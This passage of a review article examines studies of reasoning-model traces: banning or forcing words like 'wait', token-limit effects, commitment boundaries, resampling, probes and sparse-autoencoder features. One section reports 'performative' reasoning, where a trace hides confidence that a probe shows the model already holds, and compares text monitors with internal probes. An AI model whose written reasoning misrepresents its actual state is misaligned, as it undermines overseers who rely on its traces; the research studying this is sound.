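Yu and colleagues also measured how often the model solved a problem at least once in 16 attempts. Masking the markers raised this from 48.1% to 58.8% on AIME 2024, or about three more problems out of 30, and by 2 points or less on the other benchmarks. But masking lowered the smaller model's accuracy on AIME 2024 from 15.1% to 10.1% with one attempt, and made almost no difference with 16. The prompt helped the smaller model most on BIG-Bench Hard, where its success rate with 16 attempts rose from 64.5% to 81.3%.

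Yu and colleagues conclude that the markers have a specific role, because masking them gave better accuracy than masking frequency-matched control words. But the control words include "number", "each" and "total", which a model needs to state most word problems. The comparison therefore shows that the model needs "wait" and "hmm" less than it needs "number". Sentence openers that express no doubt, such as "so" and "next", would be a better control.

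The list of markers is also very broad. Its 31 different words include "I", "we", "let", "consider", "assume", "using" and "case", though not "but" or "however". The ban also covers lower-case forms, including "i", the usual symbol for an index and for the imaginary unit. A model under this ban can't write "Let x be the number of apples", so any change in accuracy could come from losing such phrases rather than expressions of doubt.

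The prompt is an even less precise test. It changes the style of the whole response, and on MMLU-Pro the instruction to avoid "wait" sometimes made the word more common.

### How a token limit can reverse the result

Yu and colleagues' limit of 4,096 tokens favours anything that shortens traces. In tests by Wang and colleagues, the same 7B model without a ban averaged 7,755 tokens on AIME 2024 problems, nearly twice that limit, so many of its traces must have been cut off in Yu and colleagues' tests. The 1.5B model's score on MMLU-Pro also suggests truncation. It got 7.7% without a ban, less than the 10% or so expected from guessing among ten options, so many responses probably contained no usable answer.

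If an unfinished response counts as wrong, then

accuracy = share of responses that finish × accuracy of those that finish

Suppose a ban makes the reasoning worse, so that accuracy among finished responses drops from 60% to 50%, but also makes traces shorter:

| Limit | Finish without ban | Accuracy without ban | Finish with ban | Accuracy with ban |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 32,768 tokens | 100% | 60% | 100% | 50% |
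| 4,096 tokens | 30% | 18% | 50% | 25% |

The same ban costs 10 points with the generous limit and gains 7 with the tight one.

The published results for the 7B model on AIME 2024 follow this pattern. Its accuracy fell from 34.7% to 26.7% under NoWait, which allowed 32,768 tokens, and rose from 21.6% to 23.4% in the study by Yu and colleagues, which allowed 4,096. The two studies also used different word lists, so the token limit may not be the only reason their results differ.

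A tight limit can also explain why the gain was much larger with 16 attempts. Suppose a model has a 1% chance of solving a hard problem within the limit, and shorter traces raise this to 3%. The gain is 2 points with one attempt, but with 16 independent attempts the chance of at least one success rises from 15% (1 − 0.99¹⁶) to 39% (1 − 0.97¹⁶). Shorter traces could therefore produce the larger gains at 16 attempts without changing how the model searches for solutions. Yu and colleagues instead take those gains as evidence that the markers change which solutions a model samples but not its underlying ability.

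The token limit appears to have affected Ding and colleagues' results too. Without the ban, responses to AIME 2024 problems averaged 7,410 tokens, and the limit was 8,192. If the responses that finished averaged 5,000 tokens, about three quarters of all responses hit the limit.

Ding and colleagues attribute 86% of failures without the ban, and 37% with it, to excessive reflection or running out of room. If these are shares of all wrong answers, other kinds of failure rose from 14% to 63% of the total. Since accuracy hardly changed, the ban mostly replaced one kind of failure with another. Many of the long traces may have been on problems the model couldn't solve anyway, or the ban may have introduced new mistakes.

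### What a ban tests

When a word is banned, the model can often take the same step in different words. When Qian and colleagues banned "Wait", the model sometimes wrote "But wait" instead, which uses a different token. They suggest that such substitutions explain why accuracy didn't fall steadily as they banned more words.

NoWait bans the different spellings of each marker, but models still checked their work. On one problem with two equations, Qwen3-32B rejected a false solution and tested its final numbers in both equations. Without the ban, it also derived the same result several more times. In a trace from the masking experiment, a model wrote "There must be a mistake in my understanding", then reread the problem and changed its answer.

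Yu and colleagues had GPT-5.4-mini judge whether each response contained checking or revision. For the 7B model on GSM8K, almost every response that had contained reflection still did under masking, while the prompt removed it from many. Accuracy fell by 1.7 points with masking and 3.5 with the prompt. One would expect the larger drop with the prompt if the rechecking matters more than the words, although the prompt changed much else about the responses.

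Banning words therefore can't show whether the model needs to recheck. To test that, researchers would have to prevent the rechecking itself, for example by having a judge detect each recheck, however it is worded, and resampling from where it began.

Lower accuracy is also hard to interpret, because a ban can push the model into text it would not normally write. In the responses with the most "wait"s, Ding and colleagues found that the model had given the word an average probability of 0.88 where it appeared. Banning the word at such a position raises the probability of another continuation from 1% to about 8%.

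NoWait bans "any", "another" and "other". In one example, QvQ-72B-Preview, a model that answers questions about images and video, replaced the first two with Chinese words and the third with the Spanish "otros", in the middle of English sentences. The question was how a pendulum's energy changes without friction. In the normal trace, the model discussed conservation of energy and compared the options. With the words banned, it described the video and gave the same correct answer without working out the physics. Wang and colleagues present this second trace as more straightforward. It is shorter, at 445 tokens instead of 2,119, but it lacks the reasoning that would justify the answer.

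Training can avoid some of this strangeness because the model can adapt. Ding and colleagues trained their 1.5B model on a mixture of ordinary responses and responses written under the ban, and gave extra credit to correct responses without the banned words. The trained model averaged 44.7% across the six benchmarks, compared with 43.7% after ordinary GRPO training and 41.5% before either kind of training. Its responses were also shorter than the GRPO model's. So a model can learn to write fewer markers without losing accuracy, at least within 8,192 tokens.

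### Differences that could reconcile the results

The four studies differ in nearly every part of their design:

| Study | Banned words | Token limit | Models | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qian and colleagues | Peak words, such as "So", "Let" and "Wait" | Not stated | Mainly distilled | Fell |
| Wang and colleagues | 17 keywords and their variants | 32,768 | Reinforcement learning and distilled | Held in the first group, fell on AIME in the second |
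| Ding and colleagues | 8 words and phrases | 8,192 | One distilled | Almost unchanged |
| Yu and colleagues | 31 words | 4,096 | Two distilled | Mixed, with most gains from masking in the larger model |

Differences in model type explain much of the conflict between the results of Qian and colleagues and those of NoWait. Qian and colleagues studied five distilled DeepSeek models and QwQ-32B, and NoWait also lowered the accuracy of distilled models on AIME. The split between distilled and other models isn't clean, though, because accuracy fell in both QwQ-32B and the distilled R1-32B when Hwang and colleagues banned the tokens associated with wrong answers.

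The token limit could explain why small distilled models maintained their performance in the other two studies. Both studies' limits cut off many traces on hard problems, so shorter traces could make up for worse reasoning.

When Hwang and colleagues banned a set of words that included "So", "Therefore", "Let" and "Now" in R1-32B, accuracy fell by less than a point. This is evidence against another possible explanation, that the choice of words matters because banning "So" and "Therefore" might disrupt ordinary deductions. The choice might still matter in smaller models, or when the list is longer.

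One experiment could separate these explanations. Researchers would apply each of the four lists to a distilled model and a comparable one trained by reinforcement learning, at several token limits, including one that hardly any trace reaches. They would report how many responses finished and how many were right. They could also ban a word at only one position and then lift the ban, so that the model could return to its usual style. Comparing many continuations from that position, with and without the ban, would measure the effect of a single "Wait".

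### Forcing a model to write "Wait"

Budget forcing, introduced in 2025 with the model s1-32B, controls how long a model reasons. To extend the reasoning, software blocks the end-of-thinking marker when the model is about to write it and adds "Wait" instead. To limit the reasoning, the software inserts the marker early. Accuracy rose as s1-32B used more tokens, which suggested that adding a single word could improve a model's answers by making it reason longer.

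The developers' own comparison gave little reason to think that "Wait" was special. On AIME 2024, extending the reasoning twice with "Wait" raised accuracy from 50.0% to 53.3%, or one more problem out of 30. Extending it with "Alternatively", "Hmm" or no word left accuracy at 50.0%. On GPQA Diamond, a cue to continue may have helped, but all three words gave the same accuracy. It was 59.6%, compared with 57.6% without any extension and 55.1% when the software blocked the marker without adding a word.

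*It's Not That Simple. An Analysis of Simple Test-Time Scaling* (2025) attributes most of the rise in accuracy to the early cuts. If a model normally needs 6,000 tokens, stopping it at 1,000 will lower its accuracy more than stopping it at 3,000, so accuracy will rise with length even if adding "Wait" does nothing. When the software added "Wait", accuracy sometimes rose, sometimes fell and sometimes stayed the same. On most problems the model largely repeated its earlier answer, and on some it switched back and forth between answers.

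Results from other models are just as mixed. In *Wait, Do We Need to Wait?*, Taveekitworachai and Pipatanakul tested budget forcing in several model families and report that it helps in some cases but not others. *Budget Internalization* (2026) describes a test on a version of Qwen3.5-4B trained with a budget of about 4,000 tokens. The researchers discarded the model's answer, removed the end-of-thinking marker, added "Wait" and let the model continue. The model used more tokens, but this didn't restore the usual improvement with longer reasoning, so neither the word nor the extra length is enough by itself.

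Qian and colleagues report better results from adding one of their peak words after the model's first response. With DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B on GSM8K, the ordinary model stopped improving beyond a budget of 1,024 tokens, while the version with added words kept improving. On AIME 2024, the added words lowered accuracy slightly at some budgets and helped only beyond 6,144 tokens. But a model that has already finished gains nothing from a larger budget, so this comparison can't separate the effect of the word from the effect of continuing. To separate them, the response would also have to be extended with a neutral word and with no word, as in the comparison for s1-32B.

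An inserted word can still strongly affect what follows, even if it doesn't improve the answer. *Mid-Think* (2026) reports that an opening "Okay" induces reasoning behaviour in a model, while the newlines after an end-of-thinking marker suppress it. "Okay" expresses no doubt, so it probably has this effect because it usually appears at the start of a trace.

Ding and colleagues inserted one "wait" into each of 100 responses that had contained none. Over the next 20 positions, the probability of another "wait" rose about a hundredfold. They describe this as a cascade that traps the model in repeated checking. But a probability can rise a hundredfold and still be small. If it rose from 0.001% to 0.1% at each position, the chance of another "wait" within those 20 positions would be only about 2%. To show a cascade, they would have to let the model continue from the inserted "wait" and count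 how many more times it wrote the word.

### Which parts of a supplied trace help

In *What Does Chain-of-Thought Contribute at Probe Time?*, Wang and Wei (2026) changed the reasoning text only after it had been written. A generator model wrote out its reasoning for a question, and a probe model read that text and gave the final answer. Wang and Wei shuffled the text in different ways before the probe read it and measured how much the probe's accuracy changed. They used eight pairings of Qwen3.5 and Gemma 4 models, some with the same model in both roles.

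These are the results for one pairing on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice benchmark, and MATH-Hard, a set of difficult mathematics problems:

| Text given to the probe | MMLU-Pro | MATH-Hard |
|---|---|---|
| No reasoning | 49.9% | 11.8% |
| All words shuffled | 69.6% | 36.8% |
| Blocks of three words shuffled | 78.3% | 57.3% |
| Sentences shuffled | 83.5% | 70.8% |
| Original reasoning | 84.2% | 72.3% |

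Shuffling the sentences hardly mattered. Even a random jumble of words gave much better results than no reasoning, and keeping groups of three neighbouring words together recovered more than half of the gap between shuffled words and shuffled sentences:

(78.3 − 69.6) / (83.5 − 69.6) = 63% on MMLU-Pro

For some pairings on mathematics, recovering half took blocks of five words. Wang and Wei conclude that the benefit comes mainly from the words themselves and from which words occur close together. They call this account local co-occurrence activation.

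Wang and Wei tested several simpler explanations. Removing sentences that announced an answer made little or no difference on three multiple-choice benchmarks, so the probe wasn't just copying a stated conclusion. Wikipedia passages of similar length on the same topic gave almost no benefit. When they shuffled the question instead of the reasoning, the probe needed much longer intact stretches, so it wasn't just good at reading shuffled text. But a calculation can contain the answer without announcing it, and shuffling doesn't remove the number. This could explain part of the benefit, especially in mathematics.

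A "Wait" could help the model that reads a trace by signalling that the next passage corrects the previous one. Shuffling the sentences obscures which passage "Wait" refers to, yet accuracy barely fell. This result makes that role less likely, since the probe doesn't seem to need such signals in these texts.

But when the generator wrote each sentence, its context contained all the earlier ones in their original order. If a "Wait" led it to fix a mistake, the corrected result would still be in the text after shuffling, and the probe could use it. The experiment measures what helps a model use finished reasoning, while banning or forcing words changes how a model writes it. To test whether the markers help a model that reads the text, one could delete only the markers and compare the effect with that of deleting equally common sentence openers.

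## Whether "wait" marks a change in the model's answer

People often say "wait" when they are about to correct themselves. To test whether the word marks a change of answer in a model's trace, researchers need to track the answer without relying on the word. Scalena and colleagues did this by forcing an answer after every sentence, and found that "wait" is about as common after the model has settled on its answer as before. Other methods give more mixed results, partly because they track different things.

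### The commitment boundary

Let pᵢ be the model's confidence in its answer when it has to answer after sentence i, and p₀ its confidence without any reasoning. The rise at sentence i is

Δᵢ = pᵢ − pᵢ₋₁

Scalena and colleagues call the sentence with the largest rise in confidence the commitment boundary. If confidence starts at 10% and is 15%, 30%, 90%, 92% and 95% after each of five sentences, the boundary is the third sentence. Its rise of 60 points is four times the next largest.

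Every trace has a largest rise in confidence, so a boundary can always be found. The useful measures are how abrupt the rise is and whether confidence falls again. In gpt-oss-20b, the largest rise was typically more than four times the second largest. After the boundary, confidence stayed above the midpoint between its starting and final values in all the traces. The boundary came early in Gemma 4's traces and around the middle of gpt-oss-20b's.

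These results describe a selected set of traces. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces in which the model was right without reasoning, as well as those in which reasoning raised its confidence in the correct answer by less than 50 points. They also measured confidence from the answer's first token, which can't distinguish 49 from 420 if both begin with the token "4". Discarding traces with such clashes removed 57% of Gemma's 90 traces on AIME 2025.

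In most of the 4,366 traces that gpt-oss-20b wrote on MATH-500 problems, the model had no firm earlier answer to overturn at a "wait", although it could still have corrected an intermediate result. A forced answer counts as a "mid-guess" if it differs from the final answer and the model's confidence is above the midpoint, and 59% of the traces contained no mid-guess. If low-confidence answers count too, only 11% contained none, because forced answering produces an answer even when the model has barely started.

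### Markers on both sides of the boundary

Scalena and colleagues compared the two parts of a trace by counting the sentences in each that had a marker among their first three words. They ignored later words because "wait" and "but" have other uses mid-sentence. For example, a passenger in a word problem may have to wait ten minutes, and "but" may just join two facts.

The rates were similar before and after the boundary in all three models. "But" opened about 12% of Qwen3-14B's sentences on each side. "Let's" was slightly more common before the boundary in two of the models, but no marker's rate shifted in the same direction in all three.

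If the rates are equal, a "wait" gives no information about whether the model has settled on its answer, but the raw counts before and after the boundary can still differ. Suppose a trace has 100 sentences and "wait" opens 5% of them throughout. If the boundary falls after sentence 20, one "wait" comes before it and four come after; if it falls after sentence 60, three come before and two after. So if most of Gemma's "wait"s came after the boundary, that would mainly reflect how early its boundary is.

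Equal rates don't rule out a link between "wait" and the boundary. In a trace of 300 sentences with a boundary in the middle, a 5% rate gives 7.5 "wait"s in the first half. If one extra "wait" always came just before the boundary, the first-half rate would rise only to 5.7%, which is easy to miss in an average. So the result is compatible with Hwang and colleagues' finding that some "wait"s come shortly before a jump in answer probability. A more direct test would measure the rise in confidence after each "wait" and compare it with the rise after other sentence openings.

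### What the later part of a trace does

Scalena and colleagues call the reasoning after the boundary epiphenomenal, meaning that it accompanies the answer without influencing it. To test this, they altered numbers in gpt-oss-20b's traces on AIME 2025 by adding or subtracting up to 5, then forced a new answer. The table shows how often the original answer survived:

| Share of numbers altered | Altered up to the boundary | Altered after the boundary |
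|---|---|---|
| 20% | 61% | 95% |
| 50% | 27% | 72% |

Altering the earlier part had a larger effect, but the later part clearly affects the answer too. Altering half of the later part's numbers changed 28% of answers.

The comparison also favours the later part, because the two conditions differ in more than which numbers were changed. The researchers kept the whole trace when they altered the later numbers, so the model could still read the intact working from before the boundary. When they altered the earlier numbers, they removed everything after the boundary, so the model had no intact working to use.

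A simple calculation shows how much a spare copy could matter. Suppose the answer depends on only two numbers in each part. If altering either one changes the answer, it stays the same in 0.8² = 64% of cases at 20% corruption and 0.5² = 25% at 50%. If the answer changes only when both are altered, it stays the same in 1 − 0.2² = 96% and 1 − 0.5² = 75%. All four figures are within 3 percentage points of the observed ones. Redundancy alone could therefore produce the whole gap, though this doesn't prove that the model works this way. Altering the earlier numbers while keeping the later part intact would be a fairer comparison.

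The later part could also be unnecessary and still lead the model to a wrong answer when someone alters it. The end of a trace often restates the answer, and a model given "so the answer is 206" may copy it even though its earlier working gave 204. Scalena and colleagues caution that later steps might have functions that a forced answer doesn't reveal, such as supporting follow-up questions.

The method of altering numbers comes from Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Can Aha Moments Be Fake?*, who reached a different conclusion about position. They altered one step at a time and measured how much the probability of the model's final answer changed. They did this once with the earlier steps intact (a change of a) and once with the earlier steps altered as well (a change of b), then calculated

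score = ½ (|a| + |b|)

Many steps had almost no effect. In the traces of the large open-weight model Kimi-K2.6 on MATH problems, about 35% of steps scored 0.005 or less. But high-scoring and low-scoring steps were mixed throughout the traces, and later steps scored higher on average. This seems to contradict the idea of a commitment boundary.

The second half of the score could explain the difference. A late sentence might only repeat the answer. Altering it might change nothing when the earlier steps are intact, so a = 0. But when all the earlier steps are corrupted, the sentence is the only good evidence left, and altering it might lower the probability of the answer from 80% to 10%. The sentence then scores 0.35, although the model didn't need it in the original trace.

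Zhao, Sun and colleagues also show that a model can fail to use a correct check. In one example, they altered the numbers before a self-verification step, and the model gave a wrong answer even though the step was correct. In another, the model followed the check and reached the right answer. This method can't reveal much about markers like "wait", though, because a sentence such as "Wait, let me check that" contains no number to alter.

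Kang, Deng and colleagues (2025), in *First Try Matters*, examined later reasoning without altering it. They used a language model to find every possible final answer stated in traces from eight reasoning models on five mathematics benchmarks. In more than 90% of cases, the next stated answer matched the previous one. The share of cases in which a wrong answer became right was mostly under 2%.

That 2% understates how often rechecking repairs a mistake, because it includes rechecks of answers that were already right. For example, if 80 of 100 rechecks follow a right answer and 2 of the other 20 repair a wrong one, the repair rate is 2% overall but 10% among wrong answers. The reasoning after the first stated answer took up 17–48% of the tokens but raised accuracy by only 1.4 to 3.5 points.

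### Internal confidence and difficulty

Boppana, Ma and colleagues (2026) present the other side of the argument in *Reasoning Theater*. They tried to predict the final answers of DeepSeek-R1 and gpt-oss-120b on multiple-choice questions from partial traces, using three methods: a probe that read the network's internal activity, forced answering, and a separate language model (the monitor) that read the text so far.

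On MMLU-Redux, whose questions mostly need recall, the probe and forced answering were accurate from the beginning of the trace, while the monitor reached similar accuracy only later. For example, when R1 was asked what the term "New World Order" meant, it wrote that it needed to recall the term and went through all four options three times, although the probe gave R1's final choice over 90% confidence from the start. On GPQA-Diamond, which is harder, all three methods started with low accuracy and improved together.

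Boppana and colleagues call reasoning performative when the model is already confident but the text doesn't show it. They measured this as the average difference between the slopes of the probe's and the monitor's accuracy. For R1, the difference was 0.417 on MMLU-Redux and 0.012 on GPQA-Diamond. For gpt-oss-120b, it was 0.435 and 0.227, so benchmark difficulty mattered less for that model.

They then had the monitor label "inflection points", paragraphs where the model backtracked, had a new insight or reconsidered. A trace counted as highly confident if the probe stayed at 90% or more throughout.

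| Model, on MMLU-Redux | Highly confident traces | Inflections per 100 paragraphs, highly confident | Inflections per 100 paragraphs, others |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 215 of 522 | 2.0 | 4.5 |
| gpt-oss-120b | 124 of 514 | 5.3 | 9.6 |

Inflections were about half as common in the confident traces. This suggests that they are not purely stylistic, but the paper's abstract overstates the result by placing them "almost exclusively" in responses with large shifts in belief. The overall rates imply that roughly 15% of R1's inflections and 10% of gpt-oss-120b's occurred in highly confident traces. The other traces also need not contain a large shift, since they would include one in which confidence rose slowly from 85% to 99%.

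The evidence on timing is weaker still. Boppana and colleagues defined a shift as a change of at least 20 points in the probability of the leading answer between consecutive paragraphs, and looked for inflections in the next ten paragraphs. On MMLU-Redux, reconsiderations were about twice as common in R1's traces after a shift as in stretches without one. On GPQA-Diamond the pattern disappeared, and for gpt-oss-120b it reversed. The results also varied a lot with window length and shift size, so Boppana and colleagues conclude that there is no simple local relationship between shifts and inflections.

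Even the positive result for R1 could partly reflect differences between traces. A trace that stays above 90% can't contain a 20-point shift, so all the shifts come from the less confident traces, which have more inflections throughout. At the rates in the table, the chance of at least one inflection in ten paragraphs is 37% in those traces (1 − 0.955¹⁰) and 18% in the confident ones (1 − 0.98¹⁰). So inflections would be more common after shifts even if they occurred at random within each trace. Comparing stretches within the same trace would remove this problem.

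In some individual traces, the word does appear when the answer changes. In a question about printing part of a tuple in Python 3, R1 first favoured the answer that would be correct in Python 2, and the probe reached 90% confidence in it. At step 38, the trace mentioned the difference between the versions, and both the text and the probe's prediction switched to another option.

### How both findings can hold

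Boppana and colleagues found fewer inflections when the model was confident, while Scalena and colleagues found equally many markers before and after it became confident. The first is a comparison between traces and the second is a comparison within them. Both would hold if hard questions led to more markers throughout the trace:

| Type of trace | Marker rate before the answer settles | Marker rate after |
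|---|---|---|
| Uncertain at first | 4.5% | 4.5% |
| Confident from the start | no such part | 2.0% |

In this invented case, a marker helps predict that a question is hard for the model, but it doesn't show where the answer changes.

The samples also barely overlap. Scalena and colleagues dropped traces in which the model was right without reasoning, which would remove most of the traces that Boppana and colleagues call highly confident. This filter removes many of the easiest questions, which may explain why Scalena and colleagues found that the model family mattered more than difficulty. One study counted words, while the other used a monitor instructed to flag only genuine changes of course, so a routine "Wait, let me double-check" counts in the first and probably not in the second.

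### Which sentences change the outcome

A trace can change direction before the forced answer does, and resampling can detect this. In an example from Bogdan and colleagues, a model had to find how many binary digits the hexadecimal number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that five digits with four bits each make 20. It then began to recheck, and in sentence 13 it started converting the number to decimal. The chance of reaching the right answer, 19, rose sharply at that sentence. Forced answering didn't detect the change there, because the model didn't work out 19 until more than 20 sentences later.

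Plans and expressions of uncertainty (which include backtracking) also had a larger effect under resampling in a second model, a distilled version of Llama with 8 billion parameters. These results are better evidence that reconsidering matters than any word count, but they cover only part of each trace. Bogdan and colleagues left out every sentence after the point where more than 98% of continuations gave the same answer, and they chose problems that the model solved 25–75% of the time. Many checks late in a trace could therefore still leave the answer unchanged. Sentences labelled as self-checking, which tend to come in the second half of a trace, had less effect on the answer.

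A late "Wait" can still affect the reasoning that follows, even if it doesn't correct the answer. One problem asks how many more 4s than 8s a printer needs to number the pages of a 488-page book. The model got 89 (the correct answer is 90) and wrote "Wait, that seems quite a large difference." Keeping this sentence, rather than replacing it, raised the probability of several later checking sentences by 25 to 32 percentage points. A later "Wait" led the model to recheck the 4s in the hundreds place, but its mistake was in the units place, and the trace ended with a wrong answer.

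Bachmann, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *The Potential of CoT for Reasoning*, used resampling to follow the chance of success through whole traces. The potential of a partial trace is the probability that the model reaches the correct answer from there, which they estimated from 128 continuations. They split each correct AIME 2024 trace into 20 pieces and looked for large changes:

| Model | At least one rise of 40 points or more between pieces | A drop of 30 points or more | Below 5% until near the end |
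|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-0.6B | 55% | 41% | 10% |
| Qwen3-32B | 36% | 18% | 0% |

These changes are far larger than sampling error, which is at most about 4 points for each estimate. The sharp rises resemble the commitment boundary, but the drops show that progress towards the right answer isn't always permanent. Scalena and colleagues could miss such a drop, because a model forced to stop may still give the same answer even if it would probably abandon that answer by continuing.

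Bachmann and colleagues also explain why a flat stretch can be necessary. A long multiplication that the model can do reliably doesn't change the potential, but the model still has to do it. A sentence before the boundary may likewise supply a needed result even if it changes neither the confidence nor the potential. The steps that raised the potential didn't always look like reflection. In one trace it rose at a step that identified a symmetry in the problem, and in another it jumped at the word "corresponding".

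Studying only correct traces can also make a word seem helpful when it isn't. Bachmann and colleagues prove that, on average, the potential never falls along traces that end correctly, even at words that don't help. Suppose the potential is 50% before a "Wait" and equally likely to be 80% or 20% afterwards. Across all traces, the average stays at 50%. But 80% of the traces that end correctly are ones where the potential rose to 80%, so the average among correct traces is 0.8 × 80% + 0.2 × 20% = 68%, an apparent gain of 18 points.

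### One marker with several functions

All of these comparisons are harder to interpret because "wait" can introduce a correction, a routine check or a second look at the question. An overall rate hides any change in the mix, as in this invented example:

| What follows "wait" | Per 100 sentences before the boundary | Per 100 sentences after |
|---|---|---|
| A correction or a new approach | 3 | 0 |
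| A check that confirms the result | 1 | 4 |
| A rereading of the question | 1 | 1 |
| All uses | 5 | 5 |

In the data from Scalena and colleagues, "wait" could be equally common on both sides of the boundary but never introduce a correction after it, or the mix of uses could be the same throughout.

Researchers have used "wait" as a sign of opposite things. Boppana and colleagues gave their monitor "Wait" as an example of backtracking. *The First Impression Problem* (2025), a study of overthinking, uses "Wait" and "But" to help locate the first point where a model has reached a decision, in traces that don't state the chosen option. Both uses make sense, since a model may write "wait" because it has found a mistake or because it has just finished and is about to check.

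Different functions could also explain an apparent conflict about difficulty. Kang and colleagues found that models restate and recheck their answers more on easier benchmarks, while Boppana and colleagues found fewer inflections when a model was confident. Easy problems may lead to more confirmation and fewer changes of course. D'Aliberti and Horta Ribeiro found that the effect of reconsidering depends on uncertainty, and that triggering reconsideration when the model's entropy was high reliably improved accuracy.

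Some evidence suggests that the functions can be told apart. *Efficient Reasoning Through Suppression of Self-Affirmation Reflections in Large Reasoning Models* (2025) used a language model to separate reflections that only affirm the previous reasoning from the rest. In a small sample, the model that wrote the traces assigned lower probabilities to the opening words of the affirming reflections than to those of the others. A low probability for "Wait" may therefore mean that the model could just as well have stopped, not that it was about to correct something.

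Researchers could sort the markers by what happens to the answer rather than by their wording. They could force an answer just before each "wait" and again at the end of the passage it opens, and record whether the answer changed, stayed the same or didn't yet exist. Doing the same for passages that open with "So" at similar points in the trace would give the base rate. Where the answer changed, resampling with and without the "wait" would show whether the word contributed to the change or the model would have changed its answer anyway.

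## Internal "reasoning features" that respond to words

Since words such as "wait" have several uses, some researchers look for signs of reasoning in the network's internal activity instead. They mainly use sparse autoencoders, which break that activity into thousands of parts called features. Some features seem to be active when a model is uncertain or rechecks its work. But researchers usually identify these "reasoning features" by comparing texts that differ in wording as well as reasoning, so a feature that only detects "wait" can be mistaken for one.

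### How a sparse autoencoder works

At every token, each layer of a network produces a long list of numbers, 4,096 of them in DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B. A single number rarely has a clear meaning, because many concepts share it. A sparse autoencoder is a small separate network that rewrites the list x as a sum of fixed patterns:

x ≈ f₁v₁ + f₂v₂ + … + fₘvₘ + a constant

The patterns v are the same for every text. The strengths f change from token to token and are never negative. A feature is one pattern together with its strength, and it is active when its strength is above zero. Training minimises

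(reconstruction error)² + λ × (sum of the strengths)

The penalty λ keeps most strengths at zero, so only a few features describe each token. Galichin, Dontsov and colleagues (2026), in *I Have Covered All the Bases Here*, trained an autoencoder with 65,536 features on one layer of the DeepSeek model. An average of 85 features were active per token, and the reconstruction captured 84.2% of the variation in the layer's activity.

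Unlike the probes that predict a model's answer, a sparse autoencoder learns without labels, so its features come without names. Researchers work out what a feature means from the texts where it is strongest. They can also steer the model by adding the feature's pattern to the model's internal activity as it writes, and watch how the text changes.

### How word statistics get into the selection

Galichin and colleagues used word counts to choose their features. They compared DeepSeek-R1's traces with standard written solutions to the same problems, listed the words that were much more common in the traces, and removed those that are common in books. From the rest they picked ten words that seemed to express reasoning. They then scored each feature by how much of its activity fell within a few tokens of these words, kept the top 200, and judged from examples that 46 of them represented uncertainty,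 exploration or reflection. Because they selected the features for being active near such words, the features' activity near hesitant words is not a discovery.

Many studies look for features that are stronger in reasoning text than in other text, without using a word list. Word statistics affect this method too. Suppose a feature has strength 5 whenever a text contains "wait" and 0 otherwise, and that "wait" appears in 60% of the reasoning texts and 2% of the others. The feature's average strength is then 3.0 in the reasoning texts and 0.1 in the others. Cohen's d, a common measure of such a gap, divides the difference between the two averages by their pooled standard deviation. Here it is 1.6, a very large effect, even though the feature only detects a single word.

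Researchers can also select features by their effect on which words the model outputs. *Controllable LLM Reasoning via Sparse Autoencoder-Based Steering* (2026) keeps only features that make a reasoning strategy's keywords more likely, which removes over 99% of the features, and then ranks the rest by how well they control the strategy. This is a reasonable way to find features for steering, and steering with them raised accuracy by 7 percentage points, but it doesn't show that the features represent the strategies. *Thinking vs. NoThinking* (2026) interprets features by the tokens that activate them most, such as "therefore", and has the same limitation.

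### Inserting a few words into ordinary text

In *Do Sparse Autoencoders Identify Reasoning Features in Language Models?*, Ma, Liang and colleagues (2026) set three criteria for a genuine reasoning feature. It must be reliably active on reasoning text and much less so on other text. It must stay inactive on text that contains phrases typical of reasoning, such as "therefore", but no actual reasoning. And it must respond the same way to rewordings of the reasoning that preserve its logic.

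They took reasoning text from two collections of traces, one of hard mathematics problems (s1K-1.1) and one of general questions. They took other text from the Pile, a large collection of mostly web text. They cut every text to 64 tokens, recorded each feature's highest strength in it, and kept the 100 features with the largest Cohen's d between the two kinds of text. They did this in 22 configurations, which combined six models with different layers, collections and ranking methods.

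For each feature, they found the words and short phrases that activated it most. They inserted a few of these into 500 ordinary texts and compared the result with 500 unchanged ones. The simplest version put three words before the text. Other versions scattered the words, replaced existing ones, or inserted pairs and triples. Each feature's class depends on the version with the largest effect. The last column below converts d, assuming normal distributions, into the chance that a random text with insertions activates the feature more than a random text without them.

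| Cohen's d after insertion | Class | Chance of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| 0.8 or more | Token-driven | 71% or more |
| 0.5 to 0.8 | Partially token-driven | 64–71% |
| 0.2 to 0.5 | Weakly token-driven | 56–64% |
| Under 0.2 | Context-dependent | Under 56% |

Ma and colleagues report that 45–90% of the features fell into one of the top three classes. This range covers their 14 main configurations, and the other eight extend it to 43–96%. These are some of the results for the mathematics traces:

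| Model | d, reasoning text against other text | d after insertion | In the top three classes | Token-driven |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-4B, layer 27 | 0.89 | 1.47 | 89% | 66% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.85 | 0.91 | 83% | 37% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B | 0.68 | 0.90 | 77% | 46% |
| Gemma-2-2B | 0.64 | 0.28 | 56% | 2% |
| Gemma-2-9B | 0.71 | 0.29 | 46% | 8% |
| Gemma-3-12B, layer 22 | 0.84 | 0.54 | 45% | 23% |

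In the first three rows, a few inserted words moved the average feature at least as much as real reasoning text did. This is strong evidence that contrasting two kinds of text mostly finds features that respond to words. In the Gemma-2 models, the inserted words reproduced less than half the original difference, and hardly any features were strongly token-driven. The headline range combines these cases because a d of 0.2 is enough to count.

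For Gemma-3-12B at layer 22, Ma and colleagues write that insertion raised activity to the level of reasoning text. The averages support this: 417 for ordinary text, 550 with insertions and 558 for reasoning text. But the medians are 26, 69 and 144, so a few very active features probably dominate the averages. By the medians, insertion closed only about a third of the gap between ordinary and reasoning text.

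The DeepSeek row uses the autoencoder that Galichin and colleagues trained, but not their 46 features, which they chose using a different score. Some of those 46 might therefore pass.

The short texts are another limitation, because a model can hardly make a mistake, notice it and correct it within 64 tokens. If Ma and colleagues kept the start of each trace, as their description suggests, most of the reasoning text consists of openings such as "First, I need to". A feature for rechecking might not have reached the top 100.

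### Counterexamples written by a language model

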